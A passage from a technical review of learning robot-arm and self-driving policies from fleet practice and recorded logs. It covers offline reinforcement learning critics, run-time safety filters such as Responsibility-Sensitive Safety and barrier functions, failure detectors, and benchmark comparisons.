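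On the long tasks, these percentages are the share of marks earned across sub-steps, not the share of drinks finished or boxes packed. Evaluators gave each of five to eight sub-steps a full mark, half a mark for a minor flaw or a single retry, or nothing. If every lost mark were an outright failure and failures were independent, a score of 91% would mean completing a six-step task 57% of the time. The true completion rate is probably higher, because some marks were lost on steps that succeeded on a retry.

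During the four hours, operators also took over when they judged it necessary, but Wang and colleagues do not report how many times. The 60 robot-hours are therefore a better measure of robot time than of human time. The team also did not test what another 60 hours of demonstrations would have achieved. The closest comparison is a version of DAgger that used a similar amount of fleet data with corrections. It scored 85%, but it started from a weaker policy.

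*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports on a fleet of up to 96 robots that learned without further corrections. When an attempt fails, a search program takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the end and looks for similar stretches in successful attempts by any robot. The policy then trains more often on those stretches. The method has no critic and copies only actions from successful attempts, so it is selective imitation, not offline reinforcement learning in the strict sense.

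The starting policies had already learned from demonstrations and corrections. Practice raised their average success on five tasks from 81.0% to 97.3%, measured over 120 attempts per task on two robots that had collected none of the data. Six human operators using remote control averaged about 81% on the same tasks. So human data had brought the policies to roughly the operators' level, and practice took them past it, as the argument for practice predicts.

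Larger fleets did better at packing a phone and its accessories into a box, with 16 robots reaching 86.7% and 96 robots reaching 98.3%. Each robot practised for the same time regardless of fleet size, so larger fleets also collected more data, and we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the data being more varied.

### Why performance can fall when practice begins

A policy trained with a pessimistic critic may get worse as soon as it starts to practise, because pessimism can keep the ranking of the logged actions roughly right while setting their values too low. Suppose an arm's usual grasp succeeds 60% of the time, but pessimism has lowered its estimated value to 0.2. During practice, the arm tries a different grasp that succeeds 40% of the time, and the new data moves the estimate for that grasp towards 0.4. If this happens before the critic has corrected its estimate for the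 usual grasp, the worse grasp looks better and the policy adopts it.

Cal-QL, from 2023, corrects the scale before practice starts. It changes CQL's penalty to

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[\max\{Q(s,a),\,V^{\pi_\beta}(s)\}\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

where the second term in the maximum is the average return that the behaviour policy got from that state. Once an estimate falls below this average, the penalty stops pushing it down. If the demonstrators' grasps succeeded half of the time, the estimate for the usual grasp would settle near 0.5 or above, and a new grasp worth 0.4 would not tempt the policy.

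Another common precaution is to keep mixing the old log into the training data, which steadies the critic but devotes much of the training to old experience. Warm-start reinforcement learning (WSRL), from 2024, drops the log when online training begins. The pre-trained policy first makes a small number of attempts without any updates. An ordinary online algorithm without pessimism then takes over and uses these attempts to correct the critic in the states the robot now visits.

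Wang and colleagues keep the log, which supplies about half of each training batch, and relax the caution instead. Their critic resembles IQL's, but its second network learns the full distribution of Q-values among the logged actions in a state. The target then uses the value that a fraction τ of those Q-values fall below. τ starts from 0.6 offline and 0.9 during practice, and it drops wherever the estimates are widely spread. During practice, the score on the long tasks rose from 79% to 91% with this loss, but only from 72% to 78% with IQL's, so how much a robot gains from practice evidently depends on how its critic learns. The policy stays tied to the original cloned policy by the same exponential formula that offline methods use.

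Lei and colleagues use the same PPO objective for offline and online training. On the bowling task, they saw no drop in performance when training moved online, and the policy succeeded consistently after about 190 online attempts.

Policies can also get worse with practice without a pessimistic critic. The method in *Learning from Fleet Experience* has no critic, yet on two of the five tasks, training with only eight robots left the policy worse than before practice. With 16 robots, the success rate for phone packing started at 79.2%. Training on all successful attempts equally, without the search for relevant stretches, lowered it to 64.2%. With the search, a day's practice lowered the rate to 75.0% when the robots received new policies every 100 training steps, but raised it to 86.7% when they received them every 500 steps.

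### Safety while the robots practise

People provide most of the protection. In all four systems they label outcomes, and depending on the system they also watch the robots, reset the scene or take over. In the 96-robot study, each robot finished a phone-packing attempt about every four minutes, so the fleet needed about 24 labels and 24 resets a minute. Learning without corrections removes the need for skilled remote control, but it still requires many staff.

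The rewards do little to discourage unsafe behaviour. RECAP penalises a failed espresso attempt equally whether the robot drops the portafilter, spills the coffee or runs out of time. None of the four systems has a separate penalty for dangerous contact, although cost constraints like those described earlier could add one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety during execution. A policy trained for speed might therefore learn to move faster near people, as long as it still finishes the task.

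During one session of about seven working hours with 96 robots, a hardware fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, typically a lost network connection, a low battery or a joint at its limit. Restarting a robot after a fault can be dangerous because its actions come from remote servers, and one computed before the fault may arrive after the restart, when the arm is in a different position. The fleet software labels every action with the control process that requested it, and a restarted process discards any action meant for the process it replaced.

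New policies need checking too, since practice can make them worse. RL-100 has an automatic check in its offline rounds. It simulates the current policy and the candidate in a learned model of the task, adds up the critic's estimates along the way, and accepts the candidate only if

$$\hat J(\pi_{\text{new}})-\hat J(\pi_{\text{old}})\ \ge\ 0.05\,\big|\hat J(\pi_{\text{old}})\big|$$

This check needs no robot time, but it uses the same critic that guided the update. If the critic overrates a dangerous movement, the update will favour it and the check may approve it. Lei and colleagues also made one decision by hand, choosing not to run a faster version of the policy on a juicing task because it was prone to sudden jumps in the arm's position.

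RECAP's rounds leave time to try a new policy on a few robots before the rest receive it, but continuous updating leaves almost no time for this. Wang and colleagues' system sends out a new policy every 50 training steps, and in one long run it typically reached the robots within 38 seconds. They describe no test before release. A tester would need about 150 attempts to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 95% to 90%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At four minutes each, that is ten robot-hours for every update. Testing at that rate is practical only if updates are far less frequent, or if the robots work where a bad policy can cause only minor accidents, such as spilled tea.

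### Why cars are harder

Learning through practice depends on failures, and the robot arms in these studies failed often enough to learn within days. At the average rate of police-reported crashes for American drivers, a car travelling at 50 km/h would crash about once every 16,600 hours. Even a large fleet would therefore collect crash data slowly, and more frequent crashes would be unacceptable. Developers can learn from near-misses and takeovers instead, though these are only a substitute for crashes.

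Corrections also work less well for cars than for robot arms. An operator can wait to see whether an arm recovers from a mistake, but a safety driver has to act before the mistake has consequences, often within a second or two. The log then shows that the driver took over but not whether the car would have handled the situation, and the developer can't recreate the same traffic to find out, so has to guess whether the policy was at fault.

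Exploration is another obstacle. In RECAP, it comes mostly from randomness in the policy and from human corrections, but even modest random variation in steering is too dangerous on a public road. A shared policy adds to the risk because a faulty update would reach every car at about the same time.

Car makers can still use the cautious part of the method. A fleet can drive with a fixed policy and a supervising driver in each car, and send back data on takeovers and near-misses. Engineers can then retrain the policy and test it before release. Untried actions would then have to be tested in a simulator, where the traffic may not match real traffic.

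## The case for a separate safety check at run time

However carefully a developer trains a policy, it will eventually meet a situation that the log, the simulator or the practice left out. Test drives can't rule this out either. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) estimates that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and assumes that the public would accept machines only at one per billion hours. Confirming the lower rate on the road would take about thirty billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean driving those miles again.

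Supporters of a safety filter look for a guarantee in a much simpler check that runs after the policy and has a fallback such as braking. The policy may have billions of parameters, but the check can consist of a few equations, which an engineer can analyse for every speed and distance. The check only has to prevent the accidents that its rules define, so it doesn't need to drive well. Unlike a cost constraint imposed during training, it still operates in states that don't appear in the log.

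### A rule for following distance

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Their version of the idea, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns five rules of careful driving into formulas. Two of the rules are not to hit anyone from behind and not to cut in recklessly. For a car following another in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

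$$d_{\min}=\max\Big\{0,\ v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\Big\}$$

where *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at *b*ₘₐₓ. The rear car keeps accelerating at *a* for its whole response time ρ, and only then brakes at *b*ₘᵢₙ.

Suppose the rear car travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and the front car at 20 m/s. The rear car responds within 0.5 seconds, accelerates by at most 2 m/s² until then, and can brake at 5 m/s². The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers up to 12.75 metres and reaches up to 26 m/s, then needs up to another 67.6 metres to stop. The front car needs at least 25 metres to stop. The safe gap is 12.75 + 67.6 − 25, or about 55 metres.

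If the gap falls below this value, the rear car must brake at *b*ₘᵢₙ or harder once its response time has passed, and continue until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't brake harder than *b*ₘₐₓ or reverse. If the front car braked at 10 m/s² in the example, it would stop in five metres less, and the rear car could hit it at about 7 m/s.

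The calculation takes little compute because it treats each neighbouring car separately and then applies the strictest of the resulting acceleration limits. Engineers can also check the proof by computer. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to do this for motion along the lane, and translates the model into code in a way that preserves the proof.

RSS guarantees that the car won't cause an accident, as long as other drivers stay within the assumed limits. The car can still crash. For example, when it is surrounded by others on a motorway, it can't prevent one of them from driving into it.

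### Barrier functions and reachability

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) surveys such checks within a single framework. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts a filter needs: a monitor that checks the proposed action, a fallback policy that keeps the machine safe, and a rule for intervening. In RSS, the monitor compares the gap with the distance given by the formula, the fallback is braking, and the intervention is a cap on acceleration. The machine stays safe indefinitely if it starts in a state from which the fallback works, and if the monitor rejects every action that would lead to a state from which the fallback fails.

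A control barrier function describes this set with a number *h(x)*, which is zero or more in safe states and negative elsewhere. The filter looks for the action *u* closest to the policy's own choice that satisfies an inequality:

$$\min_u\ \|u-u_{\text{policy}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

Here *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. *h* can fall quickly far from danger but must not fall at the boundary, where *h* = 0.

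Suppose a car is approaching a stationary van at speed *v* from *d* metres away, and its brakes can slow it at up to 6 m/s². A suitable barrier function is the distance that would be left after full braking, *h* = *d* − *v*²/12. With α(*h*) = *h*, the inequality limits the acceleration to 6(*h*/*v* − 1). At 20 m/s, this limit reaches zero 53 metres from the van, and any closer than that the car must slow down. If it is still travelling at 20 m/s, it must brake at 4 m/s² or harder at 40 metres, and fully at 33 metres.

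Reachability analysis computes the set of safe states, so an engineer doesn't have to propose a function. The safety value *V* is FISOR's hazard value with the sign reversed, so it is negative where no sequence of actions can avoid a violation. The usual filter lets the policy act freely until *V* reaches zero and then takes the safest possible action. In the van example, it does nothing until 33 metres and then brakes fully. This interferes with the policy as little as possible, but Wang and colleagues warn that the control can chatter. Brief braking brings the car just inside the safe set, the policy accelerates, and the filter brakes again. A barrier function gives a smoother correction, though its safe set is often smaller than the largest possible one.

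The main obstacle to exact reachability is computation. The classical method stores *V* on a grid. With 50 points per dimension, a car model with five state variables needs about 310 million points. An arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, one position and one speed per joint, and would need about 6 × 10²³ points.

### Backup controllers

A filter can avoid this computation if it has a simple backup controller, such as one that brakes in a straight line until the car stops. Before accepting the policy's next action, the filter simulates that action followed by the backup manoeuvre. If the simulated car stops without a collision, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it carries out the backup manoeuvre that passed this check one step earlier, so the car always has a tested way to stop. The Caltech thesis *Applied Safety Critical Control* shows that simulating the machine under a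 suitable backup controller for a limited time provides all the information needed to enforce safety.

The better the backup, the less cautious the filter has to be. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, the van is 30 metres away and the next lane is empty. A backup that only brakes can't avoid a collision from there, so the filter would never have let the car get that close at that speed. If the backup could also change lanes, the filter would have allowed it, but the engineer would also have to analyse steering and the traffic in the other lane.

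### Speed, force and distance around an arm

Industrial arms have physical limits that work in much the same way. The current edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, dates from 2025. It absorbed the rules for sharing a workspace with people that ISO had published separately in 2016 as ISO/TS 15066. One option is to keep the arm far enough away that it can stop before a person reaches it. In simplified form, the required separation is

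$$S=v_h(T_r+T_s)+v_rT_r+d_s+m$$

where *v_h* is the person's speed, usually taken as 1.6 m/s, and *v_r* is the arm's speed towards the person. *T_r* is the reaction time of the sensors and controller, *T_s* is the stopping time, *d_s* is the stopping distance, and *m* allows for measurement errors and for a hand reaching past the sensor. An arm moving at 1 m/s that reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3 seconds, over 15 centimetres, needs 0.89 metres plus the margin. At 0.25 m/s, with equally strong braking, it needs only 0.31 metres plus the margin, so slowing down lets people come much closer.

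The other option permits contact but limits its force. The 2016 document limits the force on a hand trapped against a surface to 140 newtons, or 280 newtons for a brief impact, and the force on a trapped face to 65 newtons. A safety controller beneath the policy can enforce speed and force limits whatever the network outputs. The right limit depends on what the arm holds, since a knife injures at far lower forces than a padded gripper.

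An arm also has to touch things to do its job, so a filter can't treat every contact as a failure, as it can for a car. Locking a portafilter into an espresso machine may take more force than a trapped hand can bear, and a force reading from the wrist doesn't show which one the arm is pressing on. *SafeManip* (2026), a safety benchmark for manipulation, ran its monitor on successful human demonstrations and found violations in 0.73% of the instances it checked, because operators clipped fixtures and set objects down hard. A stricter threshold would reject more normal work, while a looser one would miss some dangerous knocks. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) gives an example of a danger that doesn't involve force, metal in a microwave, and notes that nobody can list all such constraints by hand.

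### Detectors that stop the policy

When nobody can write down a safety rule, a detector can learn to recognize signs of failure and stop the policy or call a person. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes detectors that learn from labelled failures, detectors that look for states unlike those in the training data, and detectors that query a large vision-language model.

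*SAFE* (2025) reads the internal features *e* of a vision-language-action model while the robot works. A small network *g* turns the features at each step into a number, the function σ squeezes it to between 0 and 1, and the detector adds the results up:

$$s_t=\sum_{i\le t}\sigma\big(g(e_i)\big),\qquad\text{alarm if } s_t>\mu_t+h_t$$

Here μ_t is the average score of successful attempts at time *t*. Developers set the width *h_t* using another set of successful attempts, so that at most a chosen share of new successes, say 5%, cause an alarm. This guarantee covers only false alarms, not missed failures. It holds only if new attempts come from the same conditions as those used to set the width. On simulated tasks that the detector had not trained on, a failed attempt received a higher score than a successful one in about 78% of comparisons.

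Results on real robots vary. In 40 trials of a packing task, *RoboMonitor* (2026) detected 15 of 18 failures and triggered no false recoveries. The robot recovered on its own from 13 of the 15 and completed 35 of the 40 trials. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), the best monitor chosen in advance caught 8 of 11 failures on a stove task and raised one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. Its alarm typically came two seconds before the operator stopped the robot. With so few attempts, either detector's true miss rate could be much higher or lower.

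*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compared seven failure detectors on the same recordings of a robot folding cloth, stacking plates and picking up cubes. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that trigger no alarm, so guessing scores 0.5. Averaged across the tasks, the detectors scored between 0.56 and 0.80, and the paper's own detector scored highest. That detector predicts what the scene will look like after the proposed action, so it can raise an alarm before the robot moves. But the alarms did not stop the robot in these tests, so the results don't show how many failures a stop would have prevented.

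A score of 0.80 would not be good enough for a robot that usually succeeds. Suppose the detector catches 80% of failures and interrupts 20% of successes, and the robot succeeds in 95 of 100 attempts. The detector then catches four of the five failures but also interrupts 19 successes, so 19 of the operator's 23 calls are false alarms.

The detectors are less reliable in unfamiliar conditions, where they are most needed. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE on a real arm with new objects, clutter and different lighting. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. With one policy, SAFE averaged 0.41 across alarm thresholds, and a version trained and calibrated on deliberately altered scenes and instructions averaged 0.54. Always predicting failure would have scored 0.73, because the policy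 failed in more than half of its attempts. With a second policy, the improved version scored 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for always predicting failure.

Detectors can also be designed to catch the wrong kind of failure. *OGAM* (2026) monitors which object a policy attends to. It stopped 87–100% of failures, depending on the policy, and 3–5% of successful attempts. Most of the failures it didn't stop were physical slips, in which the policy attended to the right object but the arm missed it. Near a person, these slips could be more dangerous than the failures it stopped.

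### What a filter depends on

The proofs behind RSS and barrier functions assume that positions and speeds are known. If the cameras miss a pedestrian, the filter lets the car drive on. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) use a safe-distance rule to select which of several networks controls a simulated car, but the rule uses the other cars' exact positions from the simulator, which a real car would have to estimate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that at least two independent sensing systems should be able to detect every object. If each misses one object in 10,000, both would miss the same one only once in 100 million. But heavy rain can degrade cameras and laser sensors together, in which case their failures are not independent.

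A filter also needs an accurate model of the machine. If the model uses a braking rate of 6 m/s² but a wet road allows only 4 m/s², the filter will brake too late. At 20 m/s, it would start braking 33 metres from the van, but the car would need 50 metres to stop and would hit the van at about 42 km/h. Computation delays have a similar effect because they also make the car brake late.

If an engineer always assumes poor brakes, the car may hardly be able to drive. With the rear car braking at 3 m/s², the safe gap in the RSS example grows from 55 to 100 metres. On a busy motorway, other drivers would keep moving into that gap, and the car would fall back each time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that very cautious values prevent a normal flow of traffic, and want regulators to set reasonable ones. A robot arm has the same problem when a person works within its separation distance all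 day.

The filter may also put an offline policy in states that were missing from its training log. For example, few human drivers stop sharply just behind a van and then have to find a way around it. If the filter stops the car there, the policy may propose one bad action after another, and the filter may reject them all. The critic's values are also wrong in such states, because they estimate the outcome when the car carries out the policy's own actions.

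*CBF-RL* (2025) notes that a policy trained without knowledge of its filter can behave too conservatively, so it also applies the filter during training. With the resulting policy, a humanoid robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter at run time. This approach is hard to reproduce offline because training requires data on what happens after a filtered action, and a log contains such data only if the filter was running during recording.

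### A filter over a policy trained on logs

Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, learned the filter itself from a log and placed it over a cloned policy. For each logged step from state *x* to *x′*, training moves the barrier value *B(x)* towards

$$(1-\gamma)\,\ell(x)+\gamma\min\{\ell(x),\,B(x')\}$$

where ℓ is negative in forbidden states. As in FISOR, IQL's asymmetric loss avoids the need to value unlogged actions. A second network learns how the machine moves, which the filter needs to evaluate the barrier inequality at run time.

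The table shows the results for a simulated ground vehicle that had to avoid one stationary obstacle. The earlier filters are three other barrier functions learned from logs.

| Controller | Safe episodes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 48.9% | 20.5 |
| Cloned policy with earlier filters | 92.5–93.6% | 44.6–49.7 |
| FISOR, without a filter | 95.8% | 52.3 |
| Cloned policy with V-OCBF | 98.3% | 54.9 |
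| The same, with the true equations of motion | 99.5% | 55.9 |

Every filter greatly improved the cloned policy, raising both safety and reward, so here the filters neither froze the vehicle nor left it stranded in unfamiliar states. But FISOR, which builds safety into training, beat the three earlier filters without any check at run time. The best filter still allowed a violation in about one episode in 58, on a task far simpler than traffic. Tayal and colleagues state that their barrier is not a formally verified certificate. The barrier also comes from the same log as the policy, so both may be wrong in the same places, whereas a braking formula doesn't depend on the log.

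## How far recorded data alone has carried cars and robot arms

The better a policy learns to drive or grasp from a fixed log, the less a safety filter has to correct. Nearly all measurements of how well such policies drive cars come from simulators, but some of the measurements for robot arms come from real hardware.

### How the log sets a driver's caution

Noguchi and Yamamoto trained and tested their camera-only policy in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that renders camera images from neural reconstructions of real drives in the public nuScenes dataset. They tested it on 137 ordinary scenes and 20 dangerous ones, in which another vehicle approaches the car from the front or side, or is stopped in its path.

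Each log came from twelve passes through the training scenes. The driving policies were networks trained by imitation, with noise added to their planned paths. Some logs also included a policy that picked at random among the 4,096 candidate trajectories. A new drive began every three seconds along each recording and ended early if the car crashed, left the road or left its route.

Cloning such drivers would mean copying their crashes, so the method keeps the policy close to a "pseudo-expert" instead. For each logged position, a program finds the two nearest points on the human driver's recorded path, blends the human trajectories from those points, and picks the candidate *a_E* that lies closest to the result. Training then maximises

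$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A(s,a)\log\pi(a\,|\,s)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi(a_E(s)\,|\,s)\big]$$

where *A* is the Q-value of an action minus the average Q-value of the policy's choices in that state. When the car has strayed, *a_E* serves as the kind of corrective label that DAgger gets from a person. It depends only on the car's position, however, and takes no account of where other vehicles have gone since.

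The table compares the main policies. UniAD is an earlier driving model trained by imitation.

| Policy | Collisions, ordinary scenes | Route completed, ordinary scenes | Collisions, dangerous scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 61.3% | 57.4% | 83.0% |
| Cloning the pseudo-expert, no rewards | 66.4% | 31.8% | 38.2% |
| Offline RL, kept close to the logged drivers | 69.3% | 16.0% | 17.9% |
| Offline RL with pseudo-expert, log with two noise levels | 51.1% | 52.8% | 29.9% |
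| Offline RL with pseudo-expert, half the log random | 35.8% | 72.0% | 74.7% |

The policies in the second and fourth rows use the same kind of network and the same pseudo-expert, but the one that also learned from rewards crashed less in dangerous scenes and got much further in ordinary ones. The pseudo-expert was also necessary. Without it (α = 0), the policy collided in 87.3% of dangerous scenes, as one would expect when a critic chooses among thousands of actions that the log barely covers.

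Even so, the best-balanced policy crashed in 70 of 137 ordinary scenes (51.1%), while UniAD's rate corresponds to 84 of 137. If each scene was driven once, the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could be chance. Noguchi and Yamamoto call the policy with the fewest crashes in dangerous scenes overly conservative, but it collided in more than two thirds of the ordinary scenes while completing 16% of its routes.

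The last two rows differ mainly in the log. To study the log's effect, Noguchi and Yamamoto trained policies on logs from 21 mixtures of drivers. With a single driver and little noise, the policy collided in 30.6% of dangerous scenes and completed 36.7% of its ordinary routes. With four times the noise, it completed 70.9% of the routes but was worse at stopping, and collided in 69.4% of dangerous scenes.

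They hypothesize that the policy's behavior depends on which actions the critic can compare. In a log full of random swerves on straight roads, carrying on is clearly better than most alternatives, so the critic gives it a high Q-value and the policy carries on even when it should brake. In a log of nearly identical drives, the usual actions also led to most of the crashes, so the critic gives them low values and the policy tends to stop.

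That explanation is incomplete. A log with equal parts of moderate and strong noise gave a collision rate of 28.1%, lower than either part alone (45.0% and 69.4%). Adding an equal share of data from the least noisy driver should have made the policy more cautious, but collisions rose to 51.2%. Noguchi and Yamamoto give one result per mixture and don't report how much results varied across training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance variation in training.

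The collision penalty was equally hard to set. Doubling it from 10 to 20 points raised collisions in dangerous scenes from 28.1% to 37.2% and reduced progress, while halving it raised them to 46.2%. So a higher penalty doesn't necessarily make driving safer. A developer with only a log could not have found the best settings, because the comparison required driving every policy in the simulator. The headline policy uses the mixture that did best on the same 20 dangerous scenes, so its 29.9% is probably somewhat better than it would be on other dangerous scenes.

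### Support in traffic

Policy constraints normally check whether an action is common in a given situation. *Beyond Policy Support* (Selim, Cipriani and Johansson, 2026) argues that this isn't enough in traffic. The work comes from the truck maker TRATON and KTH, a university in Stockholm.

Suppose drivers often merge in front of a lorry at some junction, nearly always when the lorry slows down for them. In one record, the lorry kept its speed and the driver waited. An ordinary constraint allows merging here because it is a common action at the junction. But the log contains hardly any merges in front of a lorry that kept its speed, so the critic's estimate for that combination is a guess.

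Let *e* be the path the car took in the record, *ê* the path the new policy proposes, and *o* the paths that everyone else took. The loss of support splits exactly into two parts:

$$\log\frac{p(e,o\,|\,s)}{p(\hat e,o\,|\,s)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{p(e\,|\,s)}{p(\hat e\,|\,s)}}_{\text{car's own path}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{p(o\,|\,s,e)}{p(o\,|\,s,\hat e)}}_{\text{interaction}}$$

Selim and colleagues call the second part interaction distribution shift. As an invented example, suppose drivers wait in 60% of such scenes and merge in 30%, and the lorry keeps its speed in half of the cases where the car waits but in only 2% of those where it merges. The first part is then log 2, or about 0.7, and the second is log 25, or about 3.2. The proposed combination, in which the car merges and the lorry keeps its speed, is 50 times rarer than the recorded one, in which the car waits and the lorry keeps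 its speed. A constraint on the car's own path accounts for only a factor of two.

Nobody can estimate the probabilities of whole traffic scenes directly, so the method trains two classifiers. One learns to tell recorded pairs of *e* and *o* from pairs in which the policy's proposal replaces *e*. The other does the same for the car's path alone. If ν is the distribution of the policy's proposals, the ideal outputs of the two classifiers are

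$$g_J=\log\frac{p(e,o\,|\,s)}{\nu(e\,|\,s)\,p(o\,|\,s)},\qquad g_E=\log\frac{p(e\,|\,s)}{\nu(e\,|\,s)}$$

Subtracting *g_E* from *g_J* leaves log *p(o|s,e)* − log *p(o|s)*, but ν cancels only if both classifiers use the same proposals. The interaction shift is the difference between this value for the recorded path and for the proposed one. Training lowers the policy's score whenever the shift exceeds a threshold. It also uses a penalty on the car's own path and a cloning term.

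This calculation doesn't require predicting how the lorry would react, which is convenient but also a weakness. A merge may be safe because the lorry would have braked gently, but the method still pairs it with the lorry's recorded path at full speed. The subtraction is exact only for ideal classifiers, and real ones are trained on few examples of the rare combinations that matter most. The policy also doesn't know what the lorry will do next, so it can learn to avoid a bad merge only if something visible beforehand, such as the lorry's speed, tends to be associated with the driver not making room.

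Selim and colleagues trained on 744,832 recorded stretches of nuPlan driving, each 3.2 seconds long. In 12,108 of them, a program had shifted the car off its path and steered it back within two seconds, to supply examples of recovery. The table compares the nuPlan closed-loop scores, out of 100, of three policies with the same network and training data. ICDP is the constrained policy. The spreads are standard deviations over ten checkpoints, saved 2,000 training steps apart.

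| Scenes and traffic | Imitation | Plain offline RL | ICDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, replayed | 89.8 ± 1.2 | 89.4 ± 1.7 | 91.3 ± 1.9 |
| Validation, reactive | 82.4 ± 1.1 | 83.4 ± 2.1 | 84.3 ± 2.0 |
| Hard, replayed | 78.4 ± 0.7 | 78.8 ± 0.8 | 78.3 ± 1.0 |
| Hard, reactive | 68.2 ± 1.0 | 70.1 ± 1.1 | 72.9 ± 2.0 |
| Random, replayed | 92.0 ± 0.6 | 90.7 ± 0.7 | 93.3 ± 0.9 |
| Random, reactive | 82.7 ± 0.5 | 83.0 ± 1.1 | 86.3 ± 1.2 |
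| Average | 82.3 | 82.6 | 84.4 |

Plain offline reinforcement learning gained only 0.3 points over imitation on average. ICDP gained 2.2, mostly in reactive traffic, where a method concerned with interaction ought to help. The true uncertainty is probably larger than the spreads, because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other more than separate training runs would. The interaction term may also not account for all of ICDP's gain. Selim and colleagues describe the plain offline policy as unconstrained, so it may also have lacked the penalty on the car's own path.

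ICDP's results were uneven on InterPlan, a benchmark of more difficult encounters. It scored 51.1 in scenes with jaywalking pedestrians, ahead of 43.6 for Flow Planner, the best earlier imitation-based planner overall. But it scored 51.8 against Flow Planner's 73.0 in scenes where the car has to steer around an obstruction. The van example requires this manoeuvre, and a policy penalised for unusual combinations may be less likely to attempt it.

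Selim and colleagues also ran ICDP on a full-size autonomous truck on a snow-covered test track. The truck followed and interacted with other vehicles, including an overtaking one, and drove curved stretches alone. The researchers present these trials as qualitative evidence and give no distances, failure counts or comparison with another policy. The trials show that such a policy can control a real truck, but they don't establish how reliably it does so.

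### Logs compared with practice

DriveZero, the Xiaomi policy trained in simulation, averages 93.57 on nuPlan, compared with 84.4 for ICDP. Each average covers three sets of scenes, with both replayed and reactive traffic. On hard scenes with reactive traffic, DriveZero scored about 89 and ICDP 72.9.

DriveZero's search at every decision adds about half a point to its score. More importantly, it practised in traffic much like the benchmark's, while ICDP never drove in the simulator during training. Some of DriveZero's nine-point lead may therefore come from familiarity with the test, and the lead might be smaller among real drivers. The two also differ in their networks, rewards and computing budgets, and nobody has trained both on equal terms. Still, the comparison suggests that, on this benchmark, practice helps more than any improvement Selim and colleagues obtained from the log.

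Guillen-Perez, an independent researcher, reported a much larger gain from applying conservative Q-learning to about 200,000 scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. He calculated rewards from the recordings, crediting progress along the route and penalising harsh movements and times to collision below 2.5 seconds. He then compared the resulting policy with a cloned policy that used the same type of network, running both on 1,000 unseen scenes.

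The cloned policy succeeded in 17.3% of the scenes and collided in 31.1%. Conservative Q-learning succeeded in 54.4%, collided in 4.1%, and never left the road. By these figures, it succeeded 3.1 times as often and collided 7.6 times less often than the cloned policy, while the paper's abstract gives 3.2 and 7.4. In at least 41% of the scenes it neither succeeded nor crashed, so it may have avoided some collisions by not reaching its destination.

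Some of the gap exists because the imitator was weak. Guillen-Perez's cloned driver crashed in almost a third of its drives, so it represents imitation poorly. In the Waymo study by Lu and colleagues, a cloned driver collided or left the road in only 3.64% of the full test set, which is lower than the collision rate of Guillen-Perez's best policy, though the two studies used different scenes and inputs, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. In the TRATON study, the imitator was strong, matching Flow Planner's average, and plain offline reinforcement learning barely improved on it.

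Guillen-Perez also gives both policies ten points along the path the human driver later took, so they receive part of what they are supposed to work out. On a real trip, a navigation system could supply the streets, but not the exact line a person would have driven around a parked van.

### Luck mistaken for skill

Sequence models such as the Constrained Decision Transformer imitate the logged actions that preceded the requested return. This goes wrong in traffic because a good result may have depended on what another driver did.

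A model that fits the log perfectly chooses actions with probability

$$p(a\,|\,s,R)\ \propto\ \pi_\beta(a\,|\,s)\;p(R\,|\,s,a)$$

where *R* is the return that the user requests. Suppose that a car is waiting to turn across oncoming traffic. In the log, half the drivers pull out and half wait. An oncoming driver brakes for 98% of those who pull out, and they gain 1 point. The other 2% crash and lose 100 points. Waiting earns 0. On average, pulling out loses about 1 point, so waiting is better. But every record with a return of 1 shows a driver pulling out, so a model asked for a return of 1 pulls out every time. Its training treats the oncoming driver's decision to brake as though the car had brought it about.

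More data doesn't correct this, since the formula already assumes a perfect fit. Requesting a return of 0 would make the car wait, but it would also hold the car back needlessly at an empty junction. The user would have to know what return the car can reliably achieve in each situation, which is what a critic is trained to estimate. Q-learning with an accurate critic avoids the error because it averages over the crashes and the lucky escapes before comparing actions. So does IQL, which uses its asymmetric loss to compare actions only after this averaging.

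A cost limit gives little protection. When the only condition is zero cost, the model in this example still pulls out 49.5% of the time, compared with 50% in the log, because pulling out rarely led to a crash. Su and colleagues' method, which discards every record that exceeds the limit, may remove all the crashes from the data, which would make pulling out look completely safe.

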